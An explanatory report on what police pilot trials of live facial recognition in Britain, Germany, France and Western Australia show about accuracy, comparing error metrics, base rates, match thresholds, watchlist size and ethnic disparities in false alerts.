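# What pilot deployments of AI systems can and cannot show about real-world reliability

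## What is a pilot deployment, and what does it test?

A pilot deployment, or trial, is a limited use of an AI system in the setting where an organisation is considering adopting it. A hospital might try a diagnostic tool on two wards, or a retailer might try an ordering assistant in a few branches. The pilot tests how well the system works with the organisation's own staff, customers or patients, lighting and network connections, which the maker's accuracy figures cannot establish.

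Police trials of live facial recognition are among the best documented pilots of any AI system. This software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a set of stored images in real time and raises an alert when it finds a likely match. *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* (Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, 2025) compares four European cases: the Metropolitan Police's London trials of 2016 to 2019, South Wales Police's trials of 2017 to 2020, a test at Berlin's Südkreuz railway station in 2017 and 2018, and a three-day test at the 2019 Nice carnival. A more recent trial ran in Western Australia from 22 June to 31 October 2026, according to the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page.

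### Between the laboratory and full use

An international standard covers the testing of biometric systems, which recognise people by bodily measurements. *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting*, an overview by the American standards agency NIST, lists three types of test: technology, scenario and operational evaluation. In a technology evaluation, as ISO/IEC (2007) defines it, testers run the algorithm on a stored collection of images or video. In a scenario evaluation, live test subjects present themselves to real sensors. An operational evaluation takes place where the system is in use, with whoever turns up.

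A technology evaluation can test a system under conditions close to those of real use. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, took video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022 and replayed it through software from another company, Corsight. The crowds were made up of real shoppers and 401 recruits whose identities the testers knew. But no officer had to look at an alert, find the person in the crowd and decide whether to stop them, as officers would in a pilot.

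Pilots are harder to distinguish from ordinary use. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal still described the Welsh programme as "an ongoing trial", although the force had by then used the system on about 50 occasions and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Britain's Immigration Enforcement called the time-limited use it planned at a UK port in late 2025 a "proof of concept". Yeung and Li doubt that the word "trial" fits London at all, since officers there stopped and arrested people, with consequences that were "decidedly 'real'". Perhaps the most useful mark of a pilot is that the decision at the end is still open. Berlin and London both meet that criterion. In January 2020, the German interior ministry chose not to install the software at stations for the time being, while the Metropolitan Police adopted live facial recognition permanently.

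### From the camera to the street stop

Before a deployment, the police assemble a watchlist, the set of face images that the software compares with passers-by. South Wales Police drew theirs mostly from custody photographs and listed 400 to 800 people at a time in the period the Court of Appeal examined. The list for one December day in a Cardiff shopping street contained one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. Some lists also included missing people and people of possible interest for intelligence purposes. The software turns each image into a template, a string of numbers that describes the features of the face. Templates work only with the algorithm that made them, so a force that changes its software has to generate them all again.

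On the day, a camera on a marked van or a pole films the people walking towards it. The software can use only the faces in the area where they are sharp and large enough to compare, which the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official glossary for forces in England and Wales, calls the "zone of recognition". Within that zone, the software first detects faces, separating each one from the background and from its neighbours. It can miss people at this step because it has to produce a result within seconds. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory explains that in a dense crowd, the software may have to limit the number of faces it processes in each frame or skip some frames (Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*).

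Next the software converts each detected face into a template, which is a set of numbers, and compares it with every template on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, which is higher when the two templates are more alike. If the watchlist has 800 images, the software compares each passing face 800 times, and every extra image adds a chance that a stranger will look similar enough to match.

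The software issues an alert when the best score exceeds a preset number, the match threshold. The operator's screen then shows the live image beside the watchlist image. NEC's NeoFace, which the London and Welsh forces use, has a default threshold of 0.6, while some deployments of Corsight's software have used 55. These numbers are not directly comparable because each manufacturer uses its own scale. The manufacturer generally suggests a value, and the police can change it.

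If no score exceeds the threshold, the software deletes the passer-by's template at once. If one does, an officer has to judge whether the alert is credible, a step known as adjudication. The officer compares the two images and allows for things that might have misled the software, such as a hat, a downturned head, glare or rain. If the match is plausible, a nearby officer has to find the person in a moving crowd, walk over and start a conversation. Usually only an identity check at this point establishes who the person is. The Western Australian Police Force tells the public that an alert is "not, by itself, grounds to arrest".

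The human steps have failings too. *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald, 2023) records a workshop that the Alan Turing Institute and the Metropolitan Police held in 2023. Participants worried that officers bring their own biases to a flagged image, and wondered how confident an officer would feel in overruling the system. Record-keeping poses a subtler problem. The College of Policing distinguishes a "false alert", which an operator dismisses by eye, from a "confirmed false alert", where an officer has spoken to the person and found the match to be wrong. It separates true alerts from confirmed true alerts in the same way. A force's count of right and wrong alerts may therefore combine some results based on an identity check with others based only on a visual comparison of two photographs.

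### Hits, misses, false alerts and correct silences

Suppose 1,000 people walk past the camera in an afternoon, and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The software raises an alert for 9 of those 10 and for 3 of the other 990. That gives 9 correct alerts, 1 missed match, 3 false alerts and 987 people who correctly triggered no alert.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 hits | 3 false alerts |
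| No alert | 1 miss | 987 correct silences |

The recognition rate is the share of passers-by on the watchlist whom the system flags (9 out of 10, or 90%). The false alert rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom it wrongly flags (3 out of 990, or about 0.3%). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct (9 out of 12, or 75%). These figures describe the same software on the same afternoon, but they differ because each divides by a different group of people. A headline figure is hard to interpret without knowing which group it uses.

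Official definitions of the false alert rate differ slightly. The National Physical Laboratory divides by the number of people who are not on the watchlist, while the College of Policing divides by everyone who passes. In the invented crowd, this changes the rate from 0.303% to 0.300%, which hardly matters, because watchlisted people are normally a tiny part of any crowd. The definition of a passer-by matters more. Both bodies count passages through the zone when they measure recognition, so a wanted person who walks by twice gives the system two chances to recognise them. Software may also log the same passage more than once, for instance when two cameras catch one face or when somebody briefly steps behind a taller pedestrian. The laboratory had to merge such duplicates before calculating its rates. A police force that reports "faces scanned" may not have merged them, and its figure need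 not equal the number of people who passed.

The officers at the van see the 12 alerts, but they cannot distinguish the one miss from the 987 cases in which the system correctly gave no alert. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) therefore allows only one way to produce a recognition rate: put people of known identity on a special watchlist, send them through the crowd and count how often the system picks them out. Whether a trial uses these people, known as seeded volunteers, largely determines what it can show.

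### Functional performance and operational effectiveness

Yeung and Li distinguish trials mainly by whether they test functional performance or operational effectiveness. Functional performance is how well a system does its narrow task, which for facial recognition software is matching faces. Operational effectiveness is whether the system achieves the organisation's purpose in using it. Software can match faces very well and still be of little practical use to a police force if officers cannot reach the person in time, or if the watchlist is full of people nobody needs to find. One day's deployment in Cardiff illustrates the difference, with eight correct matches leading to two arrests.

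Yeung and Li read the Berlin and Nice trials as tests of functional performance, and the London and South Wales trials as tests of operational effectiveness. Berlin and Nice relied mainly on volunteers. In Berlin, each volunteer carried a transmitter that logged when they were near the cameras, so the testers could check every passage against the software's reports. In London and South Wales, the police put people they really wanted on the watchlists and sent officers after them. This design tests the whole process from watchlist to arrest, but it doesn't record wanted people who walk by without setting off an alert. In a crowd, officers also could not stop everyone the software flagged. Yeung and Li conclude that neither British programme could produce reliable evidence of the software's accuracy on the street.

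A single deployment can include both functional and operational testing if someone plans for both. The London trials produced a recognition rate, averaged over four deployments, which Mansfield uses as a baseline for his own study. Under the College of Policing's rule, such a figure requires known people in the crowd. In Mansfield's study, recruits walked through live police deployments. They were not on the officers' watchlist, so they could not interrupt the operation, and the laboratory later ran the saved video against a separate watchlist.

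Many organisations do not separate the different things a pilot can test. The Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) gives the purpose of its trial as assessing the "feasibility and effectiveness" of the technology in identifying high-risk individuals and supporting the force's strategic objectives. Testing whether the matching works, whether it improves policing, and whether it supports the force's strategy would each need different evidence.

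It is also somewhat unclear whose performance counts as functional. The College of Policing treats accuracy as the combined result of the software and the officer who reviews its alerts, while the National Physical Laboratory tests the software alone and excludes any corrections by officers. A police force that quotes the laboratory's figure is therefore reporting something narrower than what the College means by accuracy.

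### Three demands on a field test

Yeung and Li ask more of a pilot than of a laboratory test because a pilot affects real people. They say it must be epistemically, ethically and legally responsible.

Epistemic responsibility means that the test can produce sound knowledge. The organisation should state beforehand what it wants to find out, which data will count as evidence and what result will count as success, and should be frank about error rates and the limits of its method. Otherwise, almost any outcome can be called a success. The Western Australian Police Force said it would assess its trial "against set performance measures", but did not list them in that statement.

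Ethical responsibility means protecting the people a test affects from harm, which in research normally involves getting their informed consent. The Berlin volunteers had agreed to take part, but critics later objected that nobody had told them everything their transmitters recorded, including speed and temperature. Other passengers in the station could avoid the test only by following coloured markings to another area. During the first London trials, passers-by had no way to avoid the cameras until the Information Commissioner and civil society groups insisted on one.

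Legal responsibility means respecting rights and meeting legal duties, including those on privacy, data protection and discrimination. The Welsh trials did not meet this standard. The Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of the system unlawful because of shortcomings under human rights, data protection and equality law. Police still do not always consult regulators. Western Australia's information commissioner, OIC WA (2026), said in July 2026 that the police had not invited it to any formal consultation and that it had no input into the trial's design.

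These demands can conflict, and Yeung and Li do not fully explain how to resolve such conflicts. Signs that warn of cameras are a basic courtesy to the public, but they also warn people on the watchlist, a limitation that speakers raised at the 2023 workshop. If some of those people turn back, the trial no longer measures the crowd that would otherwise have come. A test on volunteers avoids most of the legal trouble and measures matching more cleanly, but it cannot show whether officers would catch anyone. Yeung and Li rank epistemic integrity as perhaps the primary benchmark because the purpose of tests is to produce valid knowledge. If they are right, a trial that scans thousands of faces but cannot answer a clear question is hard to justify under any of the three demands.

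### What reliability means

Even a trial that meets all three demands shows only how the system performed on particular streets on particular days. Reliability means that performance holds across places, times, people and scale.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to split the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning a limit on how bad failures get. One of its measures shows why accuracy is not enough. The researchers run every task several times, take the share *p* of successful runs, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average the results over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds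 in half its runs of every task scores 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but only the first lets its user learn which tasks to give it.

A regular pattern of failure is less welcome in facial recognition. A system that misses one watchlisted person in ten at random has the same recognition rate as one that always misses the same tenth. The second system would let the same people walk past the police undetected every time. Mansfield found a similar pattern on his most crowded day in Oxford Street, when the software recognised shorter people less often than taller ones, probably because other pedestrians hid them from the camera. Across his five deployments, with the same software and threshold, the recognition rate ranged from 83% to 94%. All five took place on bright, sunny days, so they provide little evidence about how the system performs in rain or after dark.

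The number of false alerts depends on the size of the crowd as well as the false alert rate. The College of Policing suggests that this rate should be at most 0.1% in most situations. At that rate, 1,000 passers-by would produce one false alert, and the estimated 38,000 people who passed the cameras on Mansfield's busiest day would produce 38. The length of the watchlist also matters. The National Physical Laboratory expects a list ten times longer to raise the false alert rate about tenfold, so long as the rate stays low. A pilot with a short watchlist on a quiet street can therefore accurately report very few false alerts and still be a poor guide to a national system.

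## How can one trial be called both 81% wrong and 99.9% right?

In July 2019, news reports said that the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition was wrong 81% of the time. The force put its error rate at about one in a thousand. Both figures describe the London trials and are arithmetically correct, but the two sides counted different things as errors and divided them by different totals.

### From 46 alerts to eight confirmed matches

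The 81% comes from counts in Fussey and Murray (2019), *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. The two researchers, from a human rights project at the University of Essex, observed the last six of the force's ten test deployments: two at Stratford in the summer of 2018, two in Soho that December and two in Romford early in 2019. They joined the officers who monitored the camera feeds, spoke to the teams on the street and attended briefings, so they could follow each alert to its outcome.

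The software raised 46 alerts. Three came before the street teams were in position, so nobody could act on them, and one was a repeat for a person already flagged that afternoon in Romford, which left 42. Officers judged 16 of these not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people. Four got away, mostly by disappearing into the crowd. Officers checked the identity of the remaining 22, and 14 turned out to be somebody else. The other eight were correctly matched to the watchlist, two in Soho and six in Romford.

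| Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 42 alerts | 19% | Alerts that an identity check proved right |
| 34 of 42 alerts | 81% | Alerts that no identity check proved right |
| 8 of 22 stops | 36% | Stops that found the right person |
| 14 of 22 stops | 64% | Stops that found the wrong person |
| 16 of 42 alerts | 38% | Alerts that officers rejected |

The 81% is the share of alerts that nobody confirmed, 34 of 42. It is also the maximum share that could have been wrong, because nobody checked 20 of those 34. Fussey and Murray note that the software was "verifiably correct" eight times and may have been correct more often. If all 20 unchecked alerts had been right, only 14 of the 42, or 33%, would have been wrong. That is hard to believe, because officers rejected 16 of the 20, and they can easily spot a mismatch in age or sex between two photographs. If they were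 right about all 16, only the alerts for the four people they lost remain in doubt, and the share of wrong alerts was between 71% and 81%. If those four alerts were right as often as the 22 that officers checked, it was about 77%. So the headline figure probably overstated the error, but not by much.

Some of the force's planners preferred to count matches. They argued several times for longer watchlists because these would produce more matches, and the lists grew from 489 entries at the first Stratford deployment to 2,401 at the first in Romford. But counting matches this way means counting wrong alerts as successes. The first Stratford deployment was the shortest of the six deployments, yet it had the most alerts for the length of its list, with five for 489 entries. None of the five led to a confirmed match.

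### When an officer's opinion decides what is false

South Wales Police's trials had their own evaluators, Bethan Davies, Martin Innes and Andrew Dawson of Cardiff University. According to Fussey and Murray, the Cardiff team counted an alert as a true positive if the human operators accepted it and a false positive if they judged it incorrect, regardless of any identity check on the street.

The Cardiff definition has the practical advantage of classifying every alert that an officer looks at, including those that no one follows up. But it makes the software's score depend on the officers. Under this definition, the 42 London alerts divide into 16 false positives and 26 true positives, an error rate of 38%. Identity checks showed that at least 14 of those 26 "true positives" were the wrong people. The software would get a perfect score from a team that accepted every alert and a lower one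 from a more sceptical team. The control room officers in London became slightly more willing to reject alerts in the later trials. If that reflected better judgement, it would have counted as a decline in the software under the Cardiff definition.

The London counts give little reason to treat an officer's acceptance of an alert as proof of a correct match. Of the 26 alerts that officers found credible, identity checks confirmed eight, or 31%. Fussey and Murray conclude that human judgement of the alerts was "extremely unreliable", which may be a little harsh. They also describe a presumption to intervene, so an officer might have sent a colleague to check a match while still doubting it. The software had already picked out the faces that looked most like someone on the list, so officers were often comparing different people who looked alike.

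Big Brother Watch (2023), a British civil liberties group that campaigns against facial recognition, sent observers to later deployments in London. They saw that officers did not stop some people who triggered alerts, and found that the force had sometimes recorded these alerts as true without any further check. Precision figures from police records may therefore be somewhat too high, even when the force has counted every alert.

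### Dividing by everyone who walked past

The force gets its figure of one in a thousand by dividing false alerts by faces scanned. At a busy site, the cameras can scan thousands of faces an hour, and alerts are rare. By this measure, the system raised no false alert for the other 99.9% of faces.

Big Brother Watch argues that this makes the technology look much more accurate than it is. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false. The force's method gives an error rate of 0.081%, even though 87.5% of the alerts were wrong. The group also imagines a deployment that scans 100,000 people and raises 17 alerts, all false. The police could still report an error rate of 0.017%, the figure they were then quoting for their software.

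British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got a single alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alert rate was 0.0003%, but the precision was zero.

The campaigners' headline figure is also a poor guide to the software the police were using by 2023, because it pools seven years of deployments. Big Brother Watch calculated that year that about 85% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts since 2016 had been false, and its table of deployments adds up to 150 false alerts and 27 true ones. But 96 of those 177 alerts, 95 of them false, came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, when the force was using an older and apparently weaker algorithm. Without that event, the false share falls to 55 of 81, or 68%. The table also seems to count the repeat alert in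 Romford as false, although Fussey and Murray left it out of their list of confirmed matches only to avoid counting the same person twice.

Another reason to be wary of "99.9% right" is that overall accuracy is almost the same whether the system is on or off, because almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist. Suppose that 20 people on the watchlist pass the camera in a crowd of 100,000. If the police forget to switch the system on, it misses all 20 and wrongly flags nobody, so it is right about 99.98% of the crowd. Now suppose that it is on, recognises 89% of the people on the watchlist, about the level that Mansfield measured for the London software, and wrongly flags 0.017% of everyone else. It misses about two people and raises about 17 false alerts, a total of 19 errors, so it is again right about 99.98% of the crowd.

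### Why precision depends on the crowd

The working system in this example still produces as many false alerts as correct ones because of the base rate, the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist.

Let *N* be the number of people who pass, *b* the base rate, *r* the recognition rate and *f* the false alert rate. The number of people on the watchlist who pass is *N* × *b*, and the system flags a share *r* of them. The number of other people is *N* × (1 − *b*), and the system flags a share *f* of those. So:

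correct alerts = *N* × *b* × *r*

false alerts = *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f*

Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and *N* cancels out because it appears in every term:

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The results below are for a crowd of 100,000, with 89% recognition and a false alert rate of 0.017%.

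| People on the watchlist who pass | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 17 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 17.8 | 17 | 51% |
| 200 | 178 | 17 | 91% |

The software is identical in each row, and so is the false alert rate. Only the number of listed people in the crowd changes.

An alert multiplies the odds that a passer-by is on the watchlist by the ratio of *r* to *f*, which here is 0.89 divided by 0.00017, or about 5,200. That is very strong evidence. But if only 20 people in 100,000 are on the list, the odds before the alert are about 1 to 5,000, so the alert raises them to roughly even. If only two in 100,000 are on the list, about nine in ten alerts are wrong.

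The formula also shows that reducing false alerts would help more than improving recognition. With 20 listed people in the crowd, halving the false alert rate would raise precision from 51% to 68%, while perfect recognition would raise it only to 54%.

Adding names to a watchlist can raise or lower precision. It raises the base rate if the new people are likely to pass the camera, but it raises the false alert rate either way. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using the technology, observes in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that nearly every list the force uses is longer than the one before. She suspects that officers keep adding people to a standard list instead of choosing those likely to be in the area. If she is right, the additions lower precision wherever the new people are unlikely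 to turn up.

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, similarly warned that a system with a supposed accuracy of 99.9% would produce a huge volume of false alerts in a crowd of 100,000 commuters. If the remaining 0.1% is the false alert rate, that would be 100 false alerts. The reasoning is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the assumed rate, and police in Western Australia later reported a rate about 150 times lower.

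### Western Australia in 2026 and London since 2020

The Western Australian Police Force ran 100 deployments at 43 locations between June and October 2026. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of which the force counted as incorrect. It published an error rate of 0.00065%, which is nine divided by the number of faces, or about one wrong alert per 153,000 faces. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 3.08%, or about one alert in 32.

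Both results are far better than those of the early London trials, mostly because the Australian software had a lower false alert rate. If it had wrongly flagged one face in a thousand, the rate in the Metropolitan Police's early trials, the same crowds would have produced about 1,380 false alerts beside the 283 correct ones. By the formula, precision would then have been 17%, close to the 19% of alerts that were confirmed in London.

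The choice of whom to list also mattered. The system led officers to 146 registered sex offenders, equal to half the number of alerts. A force that lists people it already supervises, many of whom live openly in the area, can expect to meet more of them than it would fugitives, and so to have higher precision. A correct alert for one of these people doesn't necessarily find someone who was hiding.

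Precision probably varied during the trial too. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, about one for every 14,900 faces. Everywhere else, they raised about one for every 4,200. If the false alert rate was the same throughout, one or two of the 15 alerts at the show were wrong, or about 10%, compared with less than 3% elsewhere. The show may have had fewer alerts per face because fewer people on the list went or because the software missed more of them in the crowd, and the number of alerts isn't enough to tell which.

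London's rates have fallen even further. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025, a rate of 0.0003%. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives a total of 2,077 alerts for that period, so about 0.5% of alerts were false. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports 12 false alerts for the previous year, again from more than three million faces, which is about 0.0004% of faces.

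| Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 0.081% | 87.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police pilot, reported June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

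The Metropolitan Police's false alert rate has fallen roughly 300-fold since the trials that ended in 2019, when it was about 0.1% of faces scanned. The share of alerts that are wrong has fallen about 170-fold, from at most 81%. If only the false alert rate had changed, about 1.4% of alerts would now be wrong. The actual share is about a third of that, which suggests that the cameras now also find roughly three times as many listed people per face scanned. Longer watchlists would have that effect.

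Some accounts make the improvement look more precise than it is. South West Londoner, a local news site, reports that false alerts fell by 99.36% between 2020 and 2025, from 87.5% of alerts to 0.56%. The 2020 rate comes from seven false alerts out of eight, all from one deployment at Oxford Circus. Data for the intermediate years are also sparse. In 2022, the force deployed the system six times, and the table from Big Brother Watch shows three false alerts out of 15. By contrast, Garbett counts 231 deployments in 2025. The early rates therefore come from very little data, unlike the recent ones, but the direction of change is not in doubt.

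### Which denominator for which decision

Testers have good reasons to divide by the number of people who pass. If the software, threshold and watchlist stay the same, the false alert rate should not change with the number of wanted people who walk by. Testers can therefore use it to compare two products, or one product at two sites. Precision could differ between the sites even if the software worked equally well at both. Planners can also use the false alert rate to forecast how many officers they will need to deal with false alerts. The rate is also the chance that someone who is not on the watchlist will be wrongly flagged on one walk past the van.

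Once the system has raised an alert, the relevant figure is precision, the share of alerts that are right. An officer deciding whether to approach someone needs this figure, and so does a court judging whether the stop was reasonable. It is a serious mistake to read a false alert rate of 0.017% as a 99.98% chance that the person on the screen is the person on the list. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy. In the example with two listed people in the crowd, the true chance was 9.5%.

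Officers who make this mistake may give too little weight to evidence that the software is wrong. South West Londoner describes a case in which officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. It is unclear from the account how the officers weighed the alert, but a low false alert rate is not a reason to doubt such documents.

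Dividing by stops is better for judging the police operation, because it includes the officers' decisions. The 64% from the London trials is the share of stops in which the software and the officers together picked the wrong person. A force can lower that figure if officers judge alerts better, even with the same software. It could also make the figure look better by stopping fewer people, so readers also need the number of alerts that officers let go. Of the ten people whom the London system wrongly flagged in 2024 and 2025, officers stopped six and left four alone. None of these ratios measures whether a correct match was worth making. Garbett counts 1,130 arrests in 2025 and 925 people whom officers stopped without taking further action.

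The choice of denominator matters most when an organisation sets its criterion for success. The proof of concept that Britain's Immigration Enforcement ran at the port of Holyhead in November 2025 had a target false alert rate of 0.1%, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. The cameras counted about 7,500 faces, and the trial led to two interventions and no incorrect alerts. It met its target, but it would also have done so with seven false alerts. If the two interventions came from correct alerts, only two of the nine alerts would then have been correct, a precision of 22%. A port that wanted to avoid wrongly stopping travellers would have needed a second target, for precision.

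Figures on race raise the same problem. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black. Calculating the false alert rate for Black passers-by would also require knowing how many walked past the cameras. Garbett argues that the police deploy the system disproportionately in areas where more people are Black, Asian or of mixed ethnicity than in London as a whole. If so, Black people would make up a larger share of the false alerts even if the software were equally likely to wrongly flag people of any race. Ten cases are also too few for a firm estimate. To measure the effect of location, an evaluator would need to know the ethnic make-up of the three million faces scanned. The police keep no templates of people who do not match, so someone would have to sample the crowd during the deployments.

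## What does changing the match threshold do to the results?

The precision formula treats the recognition rate and the false alert rate as fixed, but the police can change both by moving the match threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people on the watchlist, and lowering it does the opposite. The size of this trade-off depends on the software and the watchlist, and can also depend on the ethnicity of the people walking past.

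### Two overlapping sets of scores

Every score comes from comparing either two images of the same person or images of two different people. On a graph of how often each score occurs, the different-person scores form a large hump at the low end and the same-person scores form another at the high end. The threshold is a vertical line on this graph. Different-person scores to the right of the line cause false alerts, and same-person scores to the left are misses. If the two humps did not overlap, the police could put the line between them and the system would make no errors.

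Mansfield found that scores for the same person and scores for different people overlap slightly even with good photographs. He used NEC's software to search for about 4,000 pictures of his recruits among about 178,000 police custody images. Leaving aside a pair of identical twins, the highest score for two different people was 0.653. In 13 searches, the correct image scored lower than that, typically because of glasses or shadows over the eyes. With a threshold just above 0.653, the software would have missed those 13 correct matches. With any lower threshold, it would have matched at least one wrong person.

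The overlap is much larger on the street, where people move, look away and block the camera's view of one another. When Mansfield ran the street video at a threshold of 0.64, the software failed to recognize the recruits on about 21% of their walks through the zone.

A few unusual people can also determine the threshold above which false matches stop. One recruit's photographs scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, and Mansfield could not establish why. Without that person, the software would have looked safer at low thresholds in the same test.

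### NEC's software, setting by setting

Mansfield tested five thresholds around NEC's default of 0.60 on video of about 4,000 walks. He used a watchlist of all 178,000 custody images, about 20 times as many as any force had used on the street, to produce enough false alerts to study. He then calculated the false alert rate to expect with a watchlist of 10,000 images, close to the size of the Metropolitan Police's lists at the time.

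| Threshold | Recognition rate | Recruits falsely matched | Of whom Black | Expected false alert rate with 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | below 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 1 | 1 | below 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 6 | 4 | 0.014% |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 7 | 3 | 0.017% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 15 | 11 | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 33 | 22 | 0.065% |

There are two rows for 0.60 because the results also depend on settings that determine how clear and how frontal a face must be before the software will process it. Loosening these settings for the London video raised the recognition rate from 85% to 89%, but some of the extra faces were of poor quality and more likely to match a stranger. The laboratory's main result, 89%, comes from the looser settings.

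At 0.60 and above, the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. Mansfield judged the system equitable, though seven people are too few to give that judgement much support. Below 0.60, clear differences appeared. At 0.56, the software falsely matched 22 of the 111 Black recruits, about one in five, but only three of the 170 White recruits. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher wherever operations allow it. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that he also told MPs the bias appeared at "low and easy thresholds", which he believed the police did not use.

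The table also shows that lowering the threshold can add many more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose that 20 people on a list of 10,000 walk past the cameras in a crowd of 38,000. With the standard detection settings, a threshold of 0.60 would give about 17 correct alerts and five false ones. Lowering it to 0.56 would find about two more wanted people but add about 19 false alerts, reducing precision from 76% to 43%. A police force looking for a kidnapper might accept that, but one looking for people who missed a court date probably should not.

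### The same video, another company's software

The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software on the same video. The thresholds of interest ran from about 40 to 63 on the scale used. False alerts halved with roughly every 3.5-point rise in the threshold, while recognition fell slowly. The false alert counts below come from a watchlist of 180,000 images, and the last two columns give the rates expected with 18,000.

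| Threshold | Recognition rate | False alerts | Recruits falsely matched | Expected rate, everyone | Expected rate, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 1 in 830 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 370 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 | no false alerts |

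Under the laboratory's equity test, a system fails if the difference between groups is statistically significant and also matters to the people affected. To judge whether a difference mattered, the laboratory checked whether the worst-affected group's false alert rate exceeded the College of Policing's suggested ceiling of one per 1,000 passers-by.

At a threshold of 55, the differences were not significant, so the software passed. At 50, they were significant, and the software failed with a list of 18,000 images because the false alert rate for Black women was about 1 in 370. It passed with a list of 1,800, which would lower that rate to about 1 in 3,700. Black women were still more likely than other people to trigger a false alert, but the laboratory treated the difference as unimportant because false alerts were rare. With the shorter list, the software failed only at 40, where the expected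 rate for Black women was 0.103%, just over the 0.1% ceiling.

The pass at 55 is also narrower than it looks. The rate for Black women at that threshold comes from one recruit, whom the software misidentified on about five of her ten walks. If her result is typical, a list of about 22,000 images would push the rate over the ceiling. If she is a rare exception, the true rate is much lower.

Manufacturers' scales can differ widely. At 0.70, NEC's software would have returned no wrong faces in the photograph test, apart from the twins. At the same threshold, the Cognitec software that British police use to search stored images returned at least one wrong face in about a third of searches for people who were not in the database. A force that replaces its software but keeps the old threshold could therefore get very different results.

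Quoting the error rates instead of the threshold does not entirely solve the problem. The laboratory's main results are the same for NEC at 0.60 and Corsight at 55, with 89% recognition and a false alert rate of 0.017%. But the NEC figure is for a watchlist of 10,000 images and the Corsight figure is for one of 18,000. With the full set of custody images as the watchlist, NEC's software raised 12 false alerts and Corsight's raised seven. That difference is too small to rank the products with any confidence, but the main results do not show it.

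### Longer watchlists

The rule that a list ten times longer brings about ten times as many false alerts follows from simple probability. If the chance of a false match in a single comparison is *p* and the list has *N* images, the chance of at least one false match is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *N* × *p* is small, the false alert rate is almost exactly *N* × *p*, so doubling the list doubles the rate. Recognition hardly changes, because a wanted person's score against their own photograph doesn't depend on how many other photographs are on the list. A longer list causes a miss only when someone else's photograph scores higher than the correct one and takes its place.

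For Corsight's software at a threshold of 55, the National Physical Laboratory measured the false alert rate with 180,000 images and calculated it for shorter lists. In a crowd of 38,000, the rates would produce these results:

| Images on the watchlist | False alert rate | False alerts in a crowd of 38,000 | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 1 in 570 | 67 | 89% |
| 18,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 7 | 89% |
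| 1,800 | 1 in 57,000 | 0.7 | 89% |

When false matches are common, the share of searches that return a wrong face no longer grows in proportion to the size of the list. If a third of searches already return a wrong face, tripling the list will not make all of them do so, because some searches will return several wrong faces and others none.

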